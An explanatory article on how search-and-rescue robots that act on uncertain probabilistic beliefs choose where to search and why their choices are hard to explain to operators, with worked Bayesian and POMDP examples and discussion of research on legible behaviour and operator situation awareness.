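# Explaining the decisions of search-and-rescue robots that act on uncertain beliefs

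## What does it mean for a search robot to act on beliefs?

Search-and-rescue robots are drones, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles that help people look for someone who is lost, trapped or adrift. Many are essentially remote-controlled cameras. Others choose for themselves where to look next, without knowing where the missing person is. Such a robot usually has a probability for each place the person might be. It revises those probabilities whenever its sensors detect something or fail to, and picks the action that does best on average over the possibilities. The operator, meaning the person who supervises, directs or works beside the robot during the mission, may see only a drone turning away from a valley and may want to know why. An honest answer has to refer to the probabilities.

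Suppose a hiker has not returned by nightfall. The rangers divide the ground into three areas. They estimate a 0.5 probability that she is in area A, 0.3 that she is in area B and 0.2 that she is in area C, based on her planned route and the terrain. Then they send up a drone.

Researchers call the true situation the *state*. Here it consists of the hiker's location and the drone's position, but it can include more. In *Proactive Intention Recognition for Joint Human-Robot Search and Rescue Missions* (Ognibene, Mirante and Marchegiani, 2019), the state holds the positions of a drone, the human responder it works near, and the survivor. The drone's camera returns an *observation*, which in the simplest case is either "person" or "nothing". The camera does not reveal the full state, a condition called *partial observability*, so the drone keeps a *belief*, which is a set of probabilities over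 the possible states, given everything it has sensed and done. At the start of this search, the belief about the hiker is the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every belief, including this one and any the drone might reach later.

### What an empty search does to the belief

The drone flies over A and detects nobody. How much this should lower the belief that the hiker is in A depends on the drone's chance of detecting a hiker who is there, which search planners call the *probability of detection*. This probability is one part of the *observation model*, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each true state, including misses and false alarms.

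Suppose the probability of detection is 0.8 and there are no false alarms. If the hiker is in A, the drone had a 0.2 chance of missing her. If she is in B or C, it was certain to see nothing over A. Multiplying each area's old probability by the chance of the empty result gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. These add up to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 makes them sum to one again. If trees cover A and the probability of detection is only 0.3, the products become 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.85.

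| Area | Before the flight | Nothing found, probability of detection 0.8 | Nothing found, probability of detection 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.412 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.353 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.235 |

The footage is equally empty in both cases. With the better sensor, B becomes the most likely area by a wide margin, while with the weaker one, A remains the most likely. The two areas are equally likely when the probability of detection is 0.4. An operator who watched the flight and now regards A as "done" is in effect assuming that the probability of detection is 1.

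This is Bayes' rule, and it extends to a person who moves. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, write the general update, for an action *a* followed by an observation *o*, in a form equivalent to this:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum adjusts the old belief *b* for possible changes in state, using the chance that each state *s* turns into the new state *s'*. If the hiker stays put, the sum leaves the belief about her location unchanged. The factor in front of the sum is the observation model. The denominator is the overall chance of getting that reading (0.6 and 0.85 in the two cases above).

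Observation models in working planners contain more than one number. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) simulates a drone that has to stay at cruising height and search by turning and zooming its camera. The detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate both depend on how large the target appears in the picture. The drone therefore has to balance wide shots, which cover ground quickly but give noisy readings, against slower, more reliable close-ups.

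The false-alarm rate matters most when the detector reports a person. Suppose the drone had flown over C first, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and had flagged a person. The probability that the hiker is in C would rise from 0.2 to 0.667. That leaves one chance in three that the hiker is somewhere else and the camera has flagged something like a tree stump.

### Human search planners already reason this way

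Search planners used this arithmetic before there were search robots. Bernard Koopman described the theory of search in 1946, and the first edition of the US National Search and Rescue Manual adopted it in 1959, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. Planners who follow the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) work with three quantities. The probability of containment, which many land teams call the probability of area, is the chance that the missing person is inside a given area. The probability of detection is the chance that searching the area finds the person if they are there. The probability of success is the product of the two, which planners try to maximize. For the hiker, searching A with a probability of detection of 0.8 gives a probability of success of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

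An empty search counts as a "negative" clue in this scheme. In the worked example from the U.S. Coast Guard, an area starts with a 60% chance of containing the search object, a search with a 75% probability of detection turns up nothing, and the area's probability falls to 15%. The planners do not rescale the numbers afterwards, so if the other areas held the remaining 40%, the map now adds up to 55%. A Bayesian update would divide by 0.55 and put the searched area at about 27%, but the ranking of the areas would be the same. Leaving the numbers unscaled lets planners see the chance that the search would have succeeded by now, which is the missing 45%. When that figure gets very high with nobody found, they start to ask whether they are looking in the wrong place.

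A probability of detection applies to a particular sensor, object and set of conditions. In a U.S. Coast Guard example, an aircraft flying at 500 feet and 120 knots in clear daylight, on parallel tracks three nautical miles apart, might have a 75% chance of spotting an eight-person liferaft. On land, the probabilities should come from field trials in which searchers walk a course with planted objects. The National Search and Rescue Committee's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), the official guidance for US federal land searches, gives instructions for running these trials and warns that mathematics should guide judgement in the field, not replace it. Most searches don't need the full method, because most incidents end with quick checks of trails and other likely spots. The committee cites research in which searchers found 81% of missing people within 12 hours and 95% within 24.

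The search for Air France flight 447 included an empty search that was easy to misread. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and search teams failed to find the wreck that year or the next. French investigators then asked for a map of where it might lie. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they built one. They sampled 75,000 possible locations, or *particles*, each with an equal share of the probability. For every failed search, they cut each particle's share according to the chance that the search would have detected a wreck there. This is the same calculation as in the table above, with 75,000 areas instead of three. A search team using the resulting map found the wreck within a week.

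In 2009, two ships had already listened in the right place for the beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. They would very likely have detected working beacons, according to the *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014). If the beacons were dead, the probability of detection there was close to zero however carefully the ships searched. Welsh, in his *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that analysts who had ruled out the area as already searched would have missed the wreck.

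The starting probabilities also involved judgement. Stone and colleagues blended three scenarios with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. They chose these weights in discussion with the French investigators and call them subjective. They also write that in retrospect they would have combined the scenarios differently. The Coast Guard's software for planning searches for people and ships missing at sea uses the same Bayesian approach, so subjective inputs are normal in this work and not unique to robots.

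### From the next search to a whole plan

The area most likely to contain the hiker is not always the best one to search. If trees reduce the probability of detection in A to 0.3, while B is open ground with a probability of detection of 0.8, then a search of B succeeds with probability 0.24 and a search of A with only 0.15, even though the hiker is more likely to be in A. The manuals' product rule handles this correctly. It is less useful for planning a sequence of moves, where the drone has to fly from one area to the next and each result changes what it should do afterwards.

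The standard mathematical model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Its parts, for the hiker, are these:

- the possible states: where she is and where the drone is;
- the actions: fly to an area, or search it;
- the possible observations: "person" or "nothing";
- a transition model: the chance that each action, or the hiker's own walking, turns one state into another;
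- the observation model;
- a reward for each action in each state, say 1 for finding her and 0 otherwise;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes;
- the belief at the start.

The robot cannot look up the reward of an action, because the reward depends on a state it does not know. It averages instead: it weights the reward in each state by the belief in that state. Then it adds what it can expect to earn afterwards. Lauri and colleagues define the value *Q* of taking action *a* at belief *b* along these lines:

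$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b')$$

Here *R* is the reward, *b'* is the updated belief after observation *o*, and *V(b')* is the value of the best action from there on. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest *Q*.

The sum can be done by hand if there is time for two searches, the probability of detection is 0.8 everywhere, travel is ignored and γ is 0.9. Searching A first succeeds with probability 0.4. If it fails, which has probability 0.6, the belief becomes 0.167, 0.5 and 0.333, and the best second search is B, which then succeeds with probability 0.4. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.616. Searching B first and A second gives 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.600, so the drone goes to A because that order scores 0.016 higher. Without the discount the two orders would tie, since they cover the same ground, so the preference for A comes entirely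 from the value the designers put on finding her sooner. The same formula also includes the value of an information-gathering action, which the robot takes because what it reveals will improve later choices.

### Why planners sample the future

The hiker problem has nine states at most (three places for her, three for the drone), and a computer can solve it exactly. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems of up to a few dozen states. A realistic map has far more. A drone and four targets on a grid of 20 by 20 cells can be arranged in about ten trillion ways, and each arrangement needs a probability. Looking ahead is just as hard, because with four directions to fly and two possible readings after each move, the number of possible histories grows eightfold per step and passes one billion at the tenth.

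Planners for real robots therefore settle for approximations, and many of them work *online*: they compute a good action for the current belief only, carry it out, update the belief and compute again. A common choice is partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It builds a tree of possible actions and observations from repeated simulations. Each one runs as follows:

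1. The planner draws one possible state from the belief. In the hiker search, about half the draws would put her in A.
2. It moves down the part of the tree that it has built so far. At each step it favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a situation that is new to the tree, it adds a branch and plays out the rest of the mission with some simple rule, often random moves. This is the *rollout*.
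4. It passes the reward back up the path and updates the averages along the way.

When time runs out, the drone takes the action with the best average. The record of the decision is a tree. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes such a tree, in which each node stores a visit count and an estimated value. It is an open question whether anyone can turn those numbers into a truthful explanation.

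Sampling can also fail when the reward lies many steps away, because few rollouts ever reach it. *POrTAL* (2025) raises this objection against POMCP. Ognibene and colleagues describe the same problem in rescue, where a drone may sit still at the entrance because its planner never simulates far enough to reach the survivor. They added a bonus for reducing uncertainty to counter this. To save computing time, they also kept only the 20 most likely states in the drone's belief and set the probabilities of the rest to zero. The drone could therefore come across the responder in a place that its belief had ruled out, and the program then had to rebuild the belief.

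### A drone planner as illustration

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Shrinking POMCP*, built a planner of this kind for a drone that searches a neighbourhood. The map is 400 metres square, divided into 20-metre cells, and the drone can move north, south, east or west. It has five minutes to find all its targets, which in the tests are particular vehicles, such as a red sedan. A separate program uses camera images to update a *probability map*, which shows the probability that each cell contains a target. The planner runs 3,000 simulations for every decision.

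With ordinary POMCP, the drone can go back and forth between locations because the planner's samples put the target in different places. Zhang and colleagues address this for cases where the map around the drone is nearly empty. The planner then takes a sequence of best moves from the search tree, stopping at a set length or at a cell whose probability exceeds a threshold. The drone flies the whole sequence without replanning at each cell.

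The drone receives a reward of 1 for a find and a smaller reward the first time it visits a cell, in proportion to the probability there. The designers set the weight of this extra reward, and their choice matters a good deal. When every cell started out equally likely and the discount factor was 0.995, the drone needed an average of 5.7 rounds of planning with the extra reward switched off and 22.7 with its weight at 10 (the standard errors are 1.6 and 9.7, so the exact ratio means little). An operator could not tell from the probability map which setting the drone was using.

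In a two-dimensional simulator, Shrinking POMCP found all the targets in fewer rounds of planning than three other methods: ordinary POMCP, a greedy rule that always steps to the most likely neighbouring cell, and a "lawnmower" pattern of back-and-forth sweeps. But one round of Shrinking POMCP can cover several moves, while a round of ordinary POMCP covers one, so fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less flying. In a three-dimensional simulator, Zhang and colleagues compared Shrinking POMCP with the lawnmower pattern alone. On average, 81% of Shrinking POMCP's target reports were correct, against 57% for the lawnmower pattern. However, the lawnmower drone also ran different image-recognition software, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from the planning.

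## Why is a belief-based choice harder to explain than one based on observed facts?

Suppose a robot is searching a two-room building, and a ceiling camera shows it the full state, including the victim lying in room 2. The robot drives to room 2, and the operator asks why. "The victim is in room 2" is a complete answer. The operator can check it against the camera picture, and if it were false, the robot would have gone somewhere else.

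Some robots can explain nearly everything they do by citing facts. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) deals with household robots that choose actions from stored facts, goals and plans. When such a robot unexpectedly drives to the dishwasher, its explanation gives the fact that prompted the move (the door is closed) and the action that will change that fact (opening it). The programmers call the stored fact a "belief", but it is a single statement that the robot treats as true, without a probability.

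Without the ceiling camera, the search robot has only probabilities, and the short answer stops working for several different reasons.

### The reason is a set of probabilities

Suppose a robot believes the victim is in room 1 with probability 0.6 and in room 2 with probability 0.4, and it goes to room 1. "The victim is in room 1" is a false explanation even if she turns out to be there, because the robot wasn't certain of it. "The victim is probably in room 1" is true, but it could mean a probability of 0.55 or 0.95, and an operator with a second team to send would want to know which. With two rooms, the robot can display both probabilities, but the neighbourhood drone in the previous section had a map of 400 cells, so any spoken explanation has to leave most of them out.

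Turning the belief into ordinary prose can lose the uncertainty altogether. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a paper on software agents built on language models, argues that when an agent keeps a written summary of its situation, the summary reduces the whole distribution to one best guess. It proposes using a list of short claims instead, each labeled with how certain it is. This is better, but separate claims can still hide how the possibilities are connected. For example, if two missing children are almost certainly together, a robot that reports "child 1 may be in room 1" and "child 2 may be in room 1" leaves out that they are together, which is the most useful part of its belief.

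### The operator may have missed the readings behind it

While an operator is on a ten-minute radio call, the robot passes a stairwell twice, hears nothing, and shifts most of its probability for the victim's location to the other end of the building. When the operator looks back at the screen, the robot seems to be heading the wrong way.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that a belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything in the robot's history that matters for choosing the best action. The robot can therefore discard its individual readings without planning any worse. But suppose it gives each of two rooms a 0.5 probability of containing the victim. It may have started with those probabilities and received no readings since, or it may have received two equally reliable readings that contradicted each other. The best next action is the same in both cases,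 but an operator would want to know about the contradiction, which could mean a faulty microphone or a second victim, and this information is lost if the robot has kept only its current belief.

### Finding nothing is evidence

Many sensor readings in a search detect nobody, and people find it hard to reason about those. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a victim is in a building, and she is equally likely to be in any of its eight rooms. The robot searches one room at a time, would always detect her if she were there, and finds nobody. The chance that she is in the building falls to 78% after one room, 67% after four and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that she is in the next room rises from 10% at the start to 11%, 17% and finally 33%. The operator may therefore have good reason to lose hope even as the case for searching the next room gets stronger.

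Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students this problem as a search for a letter that might be in a desk with eight drawers, along with a similar problem about waiting for a bus. Of the 61 students, 35 saw that the overall chance falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next drawer rises. Twelve got both directions right, and nobody gave the correct numbers. The most common mistake was to leave one of the probabilities unchanged, as if it were a fixed property of the desk.

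Students did better when Falk and colleagues drew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to show the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere. A third of a new group of 54 students answered correctly, and in a later survey of 109 students, 56% of the answers were correct. Yet none of these students solved the matching bus problem that came right afterwards. This suggests that a good display may help a rescue operator with the current search without teaching them to predict the next update. However, these were students working on paper, and trained search planners might do better.

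### The plan depends on readings that don't exist yet

The question "Where is the drone going?" may have no single answer. Suppose the drone is flying to a ridge. If it sees a torch from there, it will go down into the valley, and if not, it will check a hut on the other side. The drone is following a *closed-loop policy*, which chooses each move based on what the drone has sensed so far. The operator probably pictures an *open-loop plan*, a fixed sequence of moves that ignores what the drone senses on the way. If the drone turns around at the ridge, it is following a branch that was in the policy from the start, not changing its plan.

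Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, note that this branching on future observations can seem unintuitive to users. A description of only the most likely sequence of readings would be easy to follow, but it can leave out the branch that made the first move worthwhile.

### Why would a robot stop to listen?

The clearest case is an information-gathering action. The robot is in the corridor between the two rooms. The victim is in room 1 with probability 0.6 and in room 2 with probability 0.4. Searching a room takes 10 minutes and always finds her if she is there, and the rooms are so close that travel time doesn't matter. If the robot goes straight to room 1, it needs 10 minutes when it is right and 20 when it is wrong:

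$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14 \text{ minutes on average}$$

The robot also has a microphone. After one minute of listening, the microphone indicates one of the rooms, and it picks the correct one 80% of the time, wherever the victim is. It indicates room 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the belief in room 1 then rises to 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857. Otherwise it indicates room 2, and the belief in room 2 rises to 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727. Either way, the robot should start with the room that the microphone indicates, which is the right room 80% of the time:

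$$1 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 13 \text{ minutes on average}$$

So the robot should listen first. With a microphone that is only 60% accurate, the same sum gives

$$1 + 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 15 \text{ minutes on average}$$

and the robot should go straight to room 1. At that accuracy, a reading in favour of room 2 only brings the two rooms level at 0.5 each. No reading gives the robot a reason to start anywhere but room 1, so the minute is wasted. The two options break even at an accuracy of 70%.

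No statement about where the victim is, certain or probable, can explain why the robot stops in the corridor to listen. A robot with a good microphone should stop and one with a bad microphone shouldn't, even though the victim is in the same place and both robots start with the same belief, a 0.6 probability that she is in room 1. If anything, "She is probably in room 1" is an argument for skipping the detour.

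A true explanation needs other information: how often the microphone is right, how long it takes to search a wrong room, and what the robot would do after each reading. It might say that the robot would start in room 2 if it heard a sound from there, and that this possibility saves more time on average than the minute spent listening. The size of the probabilities also matters. If the belief in room 1 were 0.75 instead of 0.6, going straight there would take 12.5 minutes on average, while listening first with the good microphone would still take 13.

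### A good decision can look bad afterwards

Once the search is over, the operator knows where the victim was and can work out what the other choice would have cost. With the 80% microphone, there are four ways it can go:

| Victim is in | Microphone is | Probability | Minutes with listening | Minutes going straight to room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | right | 0.48 | 11 | 10 |
| Room 1 | wrong | 0.12 | 21 | 10 |
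| Room 2 | right | 0.32 | 11 | 20 |
| Room 2 | wrong | 0.08 | 21 | 20 |

Listening is faster only in the third row. In 68% of missions, an operator who looks back will find that going straight to room 1 would have been faster. Listening is still the better policy, because it saves nine minutes when it helps and usually adds just one when it doesn't. But an operator who judges the robot by a few outcomes could reasonably conclude that the microphone is a waste of time. The same problem arises with whole routes. In a simulation by Kraske and colleagues, the path that a user might propose after learning the target's location scored better than the optimal policy had.

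Some people may find this harder to accept than others. Konold, one of the three researchers behind the desk experiment, had found in earlier studies that certain people treat a probability as a yes-or-no prediction, so that 80% means "it will happen". To someone who reads numbers that way, a robot that searches an 80% room and finds it empty has made a mistake. (The answers to the desk and bus problems supported this idea only weakly.)

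An explanation given after the mission has to refer to the belief the robot held when it chose, so the robot must have stored that belief. The stored belief would also reveal bad choices that happened to turn out well. For example, a robot that listens with a microphone that is right 60% of the time, and does what it indicates, will save nine minutes in 24% of missions, even though listening was the wrong choice given what the robot believed.

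### Different beliefs and different goals look alike

Suppose the operator sees the robot start with room 2. The robot may believe that room 2 is more likely to contain someone. Or its belief may still be 0.6 for room 1, but water is rising in room 2 and the designers have doubled the reward for finding someone there. The expected reward is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for room 2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for room 1. The robot moves the same way in both cases, so an operator who objects may disagree with either a probability or a priority.

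In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) write that people find robots hard to understand partly because the robot and the person may use different models of the task or have different information. In a second paper, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), they warn that an explanation built from the robot's own model will fail if the listener holds different beliefs. They point to *model reconciliation* as an alternative, which means explaining by correcting the differences between the two models.

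In a rescue, the robot's model may be the one that needs correcting, rather than the operator's. If the operator has just heard over the radio that someone is shouting from room 2, it doesn't help for the robot to report a 0.6 probability that the victim is in room 1, even though that report describes its belief accurately. The operator needs to know that the robot's belief doesn't take the radio message into account.

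People can sometimes tell beliefs and goals apart just by watching. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 participants animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck, looks around a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner. They understood that he had made the detour to see which truck was there, and they inferred his goal even though the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen.

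Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings across 73 such animations with those of an ideal observer, a program that models the student as following a POMDP and infers his beliefs and desires from his path. The correlation was 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. The belief ratings also shifted more with small changes in the layout.

This is evidence that people can sometimes understand information-gathering behaviour. But the participants had a lot of help. They saw the whole scene from above, they could work out what was in the student's line of sight, and his eyesight was perfect. Someone watching a robot stand still in a corridor can't tell from its behaviour that it is listening, let alone whether its microphone is 80% or 60% accurate.

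### Isn't a POMDP easier to explain than a neural network?

Kraske and colleagues write that POMDPs are inherently more transparent than "black box" methods, of which neural networks are the usual example. They assume this and do not test it on users, though there are good reasons to believe it.

A POMDP planner stores the belief, the observation model and the rewards in a form that a program can read. An engineer can change the microphone's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, run the planner again and see the decision change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2016 method that uses templates to turn the parts of a POMDP into sentences, for example to justify an action by its expected reward. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents built on language models often infer a belief from the history of the interaction without representing it explicitly, so there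 is no belief to look up.

Explaining a neural network that had learned to search the same two rooms would also involve every difficulty described above. Its good decisions would look bad in hindsight just as often, because the cause is the uncertainty in the task. The claim that the POMDP is easier to inspect is therefore right when the task is the same.

It is less convincing as a claim about operators, because having the POMDP's parts written down doesn't make their combined effect easy to see. The robot stopped to listen because 13 is less than 14, and each of those numbers is an average over everything that might happen next, not one of the parts. The two-room problem has four outcomes to average over, which fit in a small table, but the search tree of a real planner has thousands of branches.

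The planner usually can't work out that effect exactly either, so it approximates. *Belief-State Engine* notes that solving a POMDP exactly over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Sometimes the approximation is the real reason for a choice, as when random sampling sends the neighbourhood drone back and forth. Someone who looked only at the belief and the rewards would miss that reason and might well give a plausible but false one.

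Whether an explanation works also depends on who is reading it. Persiani and Hellström observe that explanations in terms of a program's relevant features may suit an expert who studies them afterwards, but may not suit a user who doesn't know the underlying model. An operator in the middle of a search is much more like that user.

### Can the robot move in a way that explains itself?

A robot can choose less puzzling actions instead of explaining puzzling ones. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe both options, in which the robot either conforms to people's expectations or changes them by communicating. Researchers call behaviour *legible* if it lets an observer work out the robot's goal, *explicable* if it fits what the observer expects, and *predictable* if the observer can guess what comes next.

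To plan legible behaviour, the robot must estimate what the observer will infer. In Persiani and Hellström's paper on legible plans, the planner does this by comparing, for each possible goal, the cost of the lowest-cost plan for reaching it with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that also includes the actions the observer has already seen. If the ratio of the two costs is close to 1, the actions make sense for that goal, and the goal becomes more probable.

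The listening robot shows a limit of this approach. Searching room 1 takes 10 minutes, or 11 with the stop in the corridor, so the ratio is 0.91. The ratio for room 2 is also 0.91, so by this measure the stop gives the observer no information about the goal. The robot hasn't yet decided which room to search first, so there is no choice for a legible movement to reveal.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends this kind of planning to observers who see only part of what the robot does. The simulated robot moves through a maze in which some cells are hidden from the observer. The planner assumes that the observer expects the robot to take short routes to its goal, and rewards the robot according to what the observer would conclude. In one maze, the robot returned several times to a visible cell on the left to make it clearer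 that its goal was also on the left. When the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the robot in a visible cell, the robot took a longer route with more visible cells.

These robots scored higher on legibility than robots that ignored the observer, but they also had a higher travel penalty. In the maze with the goal in the middle, the penalty was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the most direct policy. Persiani and Hellström found a similar trade-off in *The Mirror Agent Model*, with a simulated agent that had to get through tunnels while showing which colour of floor it preferred. As they increased the weight on legibility, the agent's legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and its chance of getting through without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. In a rescue, these trade-offs would mean lost time and damaged robots.

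The maze experiments used a formula as the observer. A person might decide that a drone was broken after seeing it return to the same spot three times, but Lepers and colleagues did not test this. More importantly for search, only the observer in their model lacks information. The robot knows the full state and what the observer has seen. A search robot is unsure where the victim is and usually unsure what the operator has noticed, so this work solves a related but different problem.

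The robot arm in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, 2026) is closer to the listening robot, because its movements are meant to show that its perception is incomplete or ambiguous. The movements express confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity, and a study tested how well people recognised them in videos. Curiosity is perhaps the nearest match for a robot that stops to listen. An operator who recognised it in a drone would know that the drone was looking for information, but not which places it was choosing between or what reading would decide between them.

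## What does a rescue operator need to understand, and for which decisions?

An operator decides whether to let a search robot continue, redirect it, send a ground team to something it may have found, count an area as searched, or recall it. An explanation is worth the operator's time if it could change one of these decisions. In the two-room building, the microphone's accuracy matters to an operator who is about to tell the robot to skip listening, but not to one who is judging whether the battery will last for another room.

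### Who is the operator?

*A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) covers 114 incidents in which the Boulder Emergency Squad, a non-profit rescue team in Colorado, flew drones between 2016 and 2021. The incidents were searches, evidence collection, police tactical operations, wildland fires and building fires. Ray and his co-authors write as both responders and researchers, drawing on detailed logs, interviews with fellow rescuers and their own experience.

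Several people share the work of running one drone. The incident commander sets the objectives, an air group supervisor turns them into tasks for aircraft, a flight controller passes the tasks on, and a pilot flies the drone. An observer may also keep the drone in sight, while a scribe logs battery levels and a data specialist watches the video. Although one person often fills several of these roles, the five decisions don't all belong to the same person. At a wildfire in 2020, for example, the flight team sent coordinates and images of a new fire to the incident commander, who decided which crews to send.

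The pilots steered with sticks and aimed the camera with wheels or a touchscreen, which forced them to stand still and concentrate. They rarely used the automatic back-and-forth search patterns because these took too long to set up and covered all ground equally, although a missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than in the field beside it. Crews did often use the automatic modes to photograph accident and crime scenes, where the task is fixed in advance.

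Ray and colleagues want autonomy that takes over basic piloting and lets pilots convey their intentions easily. They call a POMDP planner for tracking wildfires promising but say it needs a way to take in the context and constraints operators know about. These requests are mostly about helping the robot understand the operator, and only indirectly about helping the operator understand the robot. None of the squad's drones chose where to search by reasoning over a belief, though, so the review can't show which explanations a crew would have used.

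### What does it mean to be aware of the situation?

Mica Endsley's standard definition of *situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the example of the drone flying to a ridge to look for a torch, an operator with good situation awareness knows where the drone is, understands that it is looking for a light, and expects it to go on to either the valley or the hut.

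Operators can lose awareness of the situation even when they make every choice themselves. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, studied five operators of remote-controlled robots during a 16-hour disaster drill. The robots made no decisions that needed explaining, yet the operators struggled to build and keep a picture of the situation and turned to their teammates for help. Much of the talk was about how the robot's camera view fitted what the team already knew. An explanation of why a robot turned left won't help much if the operator doesn't know which corridor it is in.

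In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels to describe what a machine should show its operator. Level 1 covers the machine's current actions, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it works under. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Placing uncertainty at Level 3 is slightly awkward for a robot that acts on beliefs, because the robot is also uncertain about where the victim is now, and that uncertainty is often the reason for its action. A display that showed probabilities only for forecasts would leave the robot's reasoning unexplained.

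### The information that each decision needs

The following table lists what an operator needs to understand for each decision. These needs are inferred from what each decision depends on, not taken from a list drawn up by rescuers.

| Decision | What the operator needs to know | What the robot can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | Its next step, and what reading would change the plan | How it compared the alternatives |
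| Redirect it | How likely each of the two places is, what news the belief includes, any difference in goal weights, and the time lost | Places that neither side is considering |
| Send a ground team to a possible find | The image, the position, and the chance that the report is true | The rest of the search plan and the goal weights |
| Count an area as searched | The probability of detection for each type of ground, and the parts the sensor couldn't see | Where the robot will go next |
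| Recall it | Remaining flight time, what it could still search in that time, and hazards on the way back | How it arrived at its belief |

### Letting the robot continue, or redirecting it

Operators mostly let a robot continue by doing nothing, often because they are busy. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, held focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia who had worked on missing-person searches. The officers said that teams report clues, sightings and empty searches, and the commander repeatedly redraws zones and reassigns people in response. They found it demanding to keep everyone up to date as the plan changed. Such a commander could probably use a sentence like "Flying to the ridge, then down to the valley if there is a light", but would have little use for the planner's averages.

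Redirecting a robot takes more information, because the operator usually has a reason that the robot lacks. During the 2020 wildfire, one drone was the lookout at a lightning fire when ground crews reported another strike. The flight team sent the drone to investigate, and it found a fire about ten feet across. News like this often arrives by voice. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 emergency responders in eight countries. Sixteen said they learn about a situation from cameras or images, and sixteen said they learn about it by talking to others at the site.

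The operator has to know whether the robot's belief already includes a report, such as the shout from room 2 in the previous section. Otherwise the operator may count it twice. If a report of a shout is four times as likely when the victim is in room 2 as when she is in room 1, it should raise the probability for room 2 from 0.4 to 0.727. If someone has already entered the report into the robot's program and the operator, not knowing this, adjusts the displayed 0.727 for the same shout, the operator's estimate will be too high, at 0.914. A note such as "includes the 14:10 report of a shout" would prevent this.

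The operator needs to see the robot's goal weights only when the operator agrees with its probabilities but would choose a different place.

### Acting on a possible find

Before sending people across a hillside, a commander has to judge how likely it is that the drone has found someone. Ruan and colleagues asked 22 responders how accurate a robot would have to be at interpreting a scene, such as identifying an object or a hazard. The 20 who gave a figure wanted, on average, 74.6% accuracy before they would trust the information and 67.8% before they would find it useful. Of the other two, one said any accuracy was fine as long as the robot's users knew how reliable it was, and the other said the requirement depends on the occasion.

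Those two replies are more helpful than the averages. Take a detector that gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether or not a person is there. If it flags a person in a place where the belief was 0.5, the report is true with probability 0.75. In a place where the belief was 0.02, the probability is only

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.75}{0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.25} = 0.058$$

A commander can't decide what to do from the detector's accuracy alone, because one report deserves far more trust than the other even though the detector is equally accurate in both places.

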